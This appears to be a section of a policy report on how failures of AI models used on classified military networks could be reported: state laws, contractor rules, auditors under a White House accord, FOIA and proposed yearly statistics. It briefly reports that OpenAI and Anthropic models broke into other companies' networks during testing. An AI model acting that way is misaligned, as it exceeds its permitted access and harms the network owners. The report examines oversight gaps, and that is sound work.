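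Even if software had launched the missile with no human check, California's law might not apply, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". A mistaken strike can be lawful under the law of war if commanders took reasonable precautions. To show that this strike was unlawful, California would have to challenge the Pentagon's account of a secret operation.

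The exclusion applies only to catastrophic risk, so it does not cover every incident on a federal network. If an intruder had altered the weights so that the model gave wrong coordinates, the resulting deaths would make this a critical safety incident, even on the Secret network. The provider's 15 days to report it would begin only when the provider discovered the incident, and Anthropic has said under oath that it has no access to the records that would reveal one.

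SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a developer, so a confidentiality term in a Pentagon agreement could remove the duty to report. This exemption would not cover a provider whose only contract is with an integrator such as Palantir, but federal secrecy law would still bar that provider from sending classified details to a state office.

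Little of what California receives will become public. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymized totals, but the report must leave out anything that would compromise national security.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) explains that companies must also report when they reasonably believe an incident has happened, whereas California requires reports only of definite incidents.

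That difference matters for classified networks, where a provider's only information about an incident may be a newspaper story. If the press reported that an intruder had tampered with a military copy of Claude, Anthropic might have a reasonable belief long before it had proof. New York also allows for a developer's limited knowledge in some cases. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes a memo in which the governor wrote that a report may describe the limits of the developer's knowledge if an "unaffiliated third party" modified the model. An integrator that retrained a model could be such a party. Claude Gov would not qualify on that ground, because Anthropic modified it.

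Amendments brought the act closer to California's, according to the law firm Davis Polk, so the final act's definition of an incident probably leaves out the false coordinates too. Both states may also accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule. Under California's text, a federal rule can qualify even if it doesn't require reports to the state.

### Cyber incident reports from contractors

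Defence contractors have reporting duties that cover classified systems. The Pentagon's standard contract clause gives suppliers 72 hours to report a cyber incident that affects sensitive unclassified defence information or the systems that hold it. They must also keep copies of the affected machines' data for at least 90 days. Separate rules require companies with security clearances to report incidents on their classified systems.

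These rules define a cyber incident as an action taken through computer networks that compromises or could harm a system or its data. The swapped digits would not normally count, because the system was working and nobody had broken in. An intruder's change to the weights would count, and the cloud operator, which watches for intrusions, would probably be the first to report it.

The reports go to the Pentagon, not to the public or to state officials. The Pentagon may warn other contractors about the method of attack, but it has no general duty to announce what happened. The standard clauses don't apply automatically to "other transactions" such as the July 2025 awards, so an AI company's duty to report depends partly on its agreement.

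### Safety frameworks and model reports

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI each publish a safety framework describing how the company will test its models for severe dangers and what it will do if it finds them. The frameworks focus on risks such as help with biological weapons, major cyberattacks and loss of control, so a model that miscopies coordinates could still pass all the tests.

SB 53 legally requires developers with yearly revenue above $500 million to publish such a framework for their frontier models and comply with it. Developers that don't face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law contains no general exception for government editions.

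The law also requires a developer to publish a report whenever it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, and the Pentagon is one. On a plain reading, a provider that retrains a model for classified work must therefore publish the model's intended uses, the restrictions on it and a summary of its risk assessments. The provider may redact details to protect national security, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as it can, and keep the unredacted report for five years.

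This could tell outsiders more about a government edition than any product announcement so far. But the developer's own framework explains how it decides whether a change is substantial enough, and a company could conclude that training a model to refuse less does not qualify. The clause on conflicting federal contracts applies here too. Claude Gov launched in June 2025, before the law, and it is unclear whether any provider has since published such a report for a classified edition.

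Companies sometimes disclose failures voluntarily. Biddle notes that OpenAI and Anthropic recently disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' networks during testing. In those cases, the companies could study what their models had done. After the strike on the market, the provider would depend on the Pentagon for any information. If the Pentagon did ask for a fix, only cleared staff could know the reason. The public might see only a better score for copying numbers in the next model's report.

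Government testers may get better access to the classified copies. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. According to JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch*, CAISI's evaluators can examine versions with reduced safeguards and work inside classified environments. But these agreements cover models before public release. A test in a classified laboratory would catch the coordinates problem only if the evaluators tried a similar task, and it would not show how a command uses the model afterwards.

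The administration has kept its wider review of frontier models largely private. Fortune (2026) reported that it does not plan to publish the voluntary framework it gave companies in August. The director of the NSA decides which models the review covers. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the cyber tests and the threshold for coverage are classified, but that the president's order did not classify the framework itself. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

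### The White House accord and its auditors

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the companies made voluntary promises about internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026) described the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as telling the companies to police themselves.

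The promises had no dates until 3 December. The White House then announced these deadlines, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| What each company will do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| Appoint an auditor from outside the company | End of December 2026 |
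| Publish a plan and timetable for technical controls | End of December 2026 |
| Bring minimum standards for those controls into force | End of January 2027 |
| Try to have a committee of independent directors check whether it is keeping its promises | End of January 2027 |

The companies have a deadline for hiring auditors, but there is no deadline for completing the audits. One aim of the controls is to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. That could help prevent break-ins like those OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, but probably not errors like the two swapped digits, because the model that made that error stayed within the systems it was supposed to use.

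The published commitments give auditors no right to examine classified deployments. The signatories could not grant that right on their own, because an auditor can examine a classified deployment only if the agency allows it. An auditor hired by Anthropic can see only what Anthropic is able and allowed to show. OpenAI may have more to show, if its safety stack works on classified networks as the company describes, but its auditor would still need a clearance and the Pentagon's agreement that the auditor had a need to know. AWS, Microsoft and Palantir, which run much of the equipment and software around the models, did not sign the accord.

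This could be arranged. Private accounting firms with cleared staff already audit the finances of intelligence agencies within the Pentagon. The accord's task force, which adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*), also has the right members. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it, and Emil Michael of the Pentagon is a vice chair. They represent the agencies that use classified models most, and they could press those agencies to admit auditors. But an audit could embarrass the same agencies, so they have a reason not to ask for one.

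Even outside classified networks, the audits could vary widely in quality. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her firm sells such assessments and would gain from stricter standards, though the gaps she lists are real. She warns that customers may mistake a favourable report on a narrow set of risks for approval of the whole system. Similarly, an audit of OpenAI's commercial service could reassure people about military deployments that the auditor never saw. Desai wants every report to state what the assessor excluded, which would at least prevent that misunderstanding.

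Critics have also questioned how much independent evaluation achieves when the company sets the terms. Aswad (2026) asks in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether Anthropic's approach to outside evaluation of its models will create meaningful oversight.

### The Intercept's records lawsuit

Anyone can ask a federal agency for records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) and sue if the agency refuses or takes too long. The agency may withhold properly classified information and companies' confidential commercial information, among other things.

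The Intercept used the law to seek the Pentagon's contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It worked with the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and asked only for final, signed documents. Their lawsuit produced more than 400 pages of paperwork for the July 2025 awards and later amendments.

The papers contain terms that neither side had announced. All four companies agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, and Google was to brief it on how foreign adversaries use AI, in classified as well as unclassified settings. All four contracts also list "autonomous systems" among the areas for which the companies would refine their models. Sophia Goodfriend, the Cambridge researcher, told Biddle that the papers cast some doubt on the limits the companies say they have placed on military use. "Autonomous systems" can include systems that never fire a weapon,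 so the phrase does not show that any company broke those limits, but reporters and legislators now have a specific term to ask about.

Later versions of the contracts added products and services to the original list, but the government blacked out their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. OpenAI could waive its claim to confidentiality and agree to the release of some of the text withheld to protect its business, but only the government can lift military secrecy.

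When Biddle's article appeared in September, the government still owed The Intercept the other contractors' equivalents of OpenAI's classified-network contract and the "correct document" it had promised in the dispute over "minimal refusal rates". That dispute exposed a weakness in FOIA, because a requester usually cannot tell whether an agency has released the right version of a record.

The Intercept is also suing OpenAI for using its articles to train ChatGPT, so it is not neutral about the company. But the contract papers came from the government, so the lawsuit does not affect their contents.

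A FOIA request about the false coordinates in the strike would face greater obstacles than a request for contracts. The requester would have to know enough to describe the records. The command could withhold the model's log and the investigators' findings as classified, or refuse to say whether they exist. A judge can read withheld records in private but usually defers to the military on what harm disclosure would cause.

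Even so, The New York Times used FOIA requests and lawsuits to obtain more than 1,300 military assessments of reported civilian casualties from the air war against Islamic State, which it published in 2021. Many described failures of intelligence or identification, with parts redacted. A similar file on the market strike could become public years later, but it would show the model's role only if investigators had recorded it and that part had not been redacted.

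The table follows the strike through each channel and adds a version in which an intruder altered the model's weights.

| Channel | The model made an ordinary mistake | An intruder altered the weights | Who would get the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No duty to report | Duty to report, if the provider finds out and no federal contract or secrecy rule prevents it | California's Office of Emergency Services |
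| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Probably no duty | Probably a duty once the provider reasonably believes it happened, with similar obstacles | A New York state office |
| Contractor cyber rules | Probably no duty | Duty to report | The Pentagon |
| Company safety and model reports | Nothing, unless the Pentagon tells the provider and allows publication | The same | The public |
| Auditors under the accord | Only if the agency admits them | The same | The company and its board |
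| FOIA | Perhaps part of an investigation file, years later | The same | The requester, who can publish it |

### Yearly surveillance statistics as a model

Intelligence agencies already publish figures about secret programmes without describing individual operations. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence has issued a statistical report on surveillance every year since 2014. It started doing so on President Obama's instructions after Edward Snowden's leaks, and Congress made much of the reporting compulsory in 2015.

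The report gives the number of foreign targets under Section 702, which rose from about 89,000 in 2013 to about 292,000 in 2024. It also counts the FBI's searches of Section 702 data for information about Americans, which fell from as many as 3.4 million in 2021 to about 57,000 in 2023. The public can use these totals to see how use of the programme has changed, but cannot identify any target from them.

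The FBI's figures also depend heavily on how searches are counted. More than half of the 2021 searches came from one effort to find possible victims of foreign hackers, and the total included many duplicates. The FBI later changed its counting method.

The report omits one of the most important numbers, which is how many Americans' communications the agencies collect under Section 702. Members of Congress have asked for this number for years, and the agencies have replied that producing an estimate would itself intrude on people's privacy. The report also covers little of the surveillance under Executive Order 12333.

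Phone and internet firms are allowed to publish how many national security demands for data they receive, in ranges such as 0 to 499. AI providers could publish figures in ranges too, if they knew the figures and the government agreed.

An AI report modelled on the surveillance statistics could include these counts:

| Figure | What outsiders would learn |
|---|---|
| Models in use on Secret networks and on Top Secret networks | How far officials rely on commercial AI for classified work |
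| Share of those systems that store the full text of requests and answers | Whether an investigator could reconstruct a failure |
| Searches for US persons, or profiles of them, that a model carried out | Whether AI is expanding surveillance of Americans |
| Model errors that contributed to a death, an injury or an unlawful search | How often serious failures happen |
| Serious failures that an agency reported to the model's provider | Whether the company has a chance to fix them |
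| Requests that a safety stack blocked, and blocks that officials overruled | Whether a provider's controls have any effect |

The Pentagon could object that publishing these figures would show an enemy how heavily it depends on AI. That is a good reason to use ranges, delay publication and avoid separate figures for each command, but a weaker reason to publish nothing, because the department already advertises how many people use GenAI.mil and how many prompts they have entered. Those figures cover unclassified work, but a total for all Secret networks would reveal little about any one operation.

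A low error count could mean either that the models work well or that nobody is checking. Publishing the share of systems with full logs would help readers tell the difference. Someone independent would also have to check the counts, since an agency has a reason to record few of its own mistakes. The government must report surveillance violations to a court, which helps make the surveillance figures reliable, but most uses of AI have no equivalent requirement. An inspector general could check the AI counts by comparing a sample of logs and strike investigations with the published total.

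Such a report might count the market strike only as part of a range, such as one to nine fatal errors that year, without naming a command or country. A senator or reporter who had never heard of the strike could then ask what the errors were and whether the agency had told the provider.
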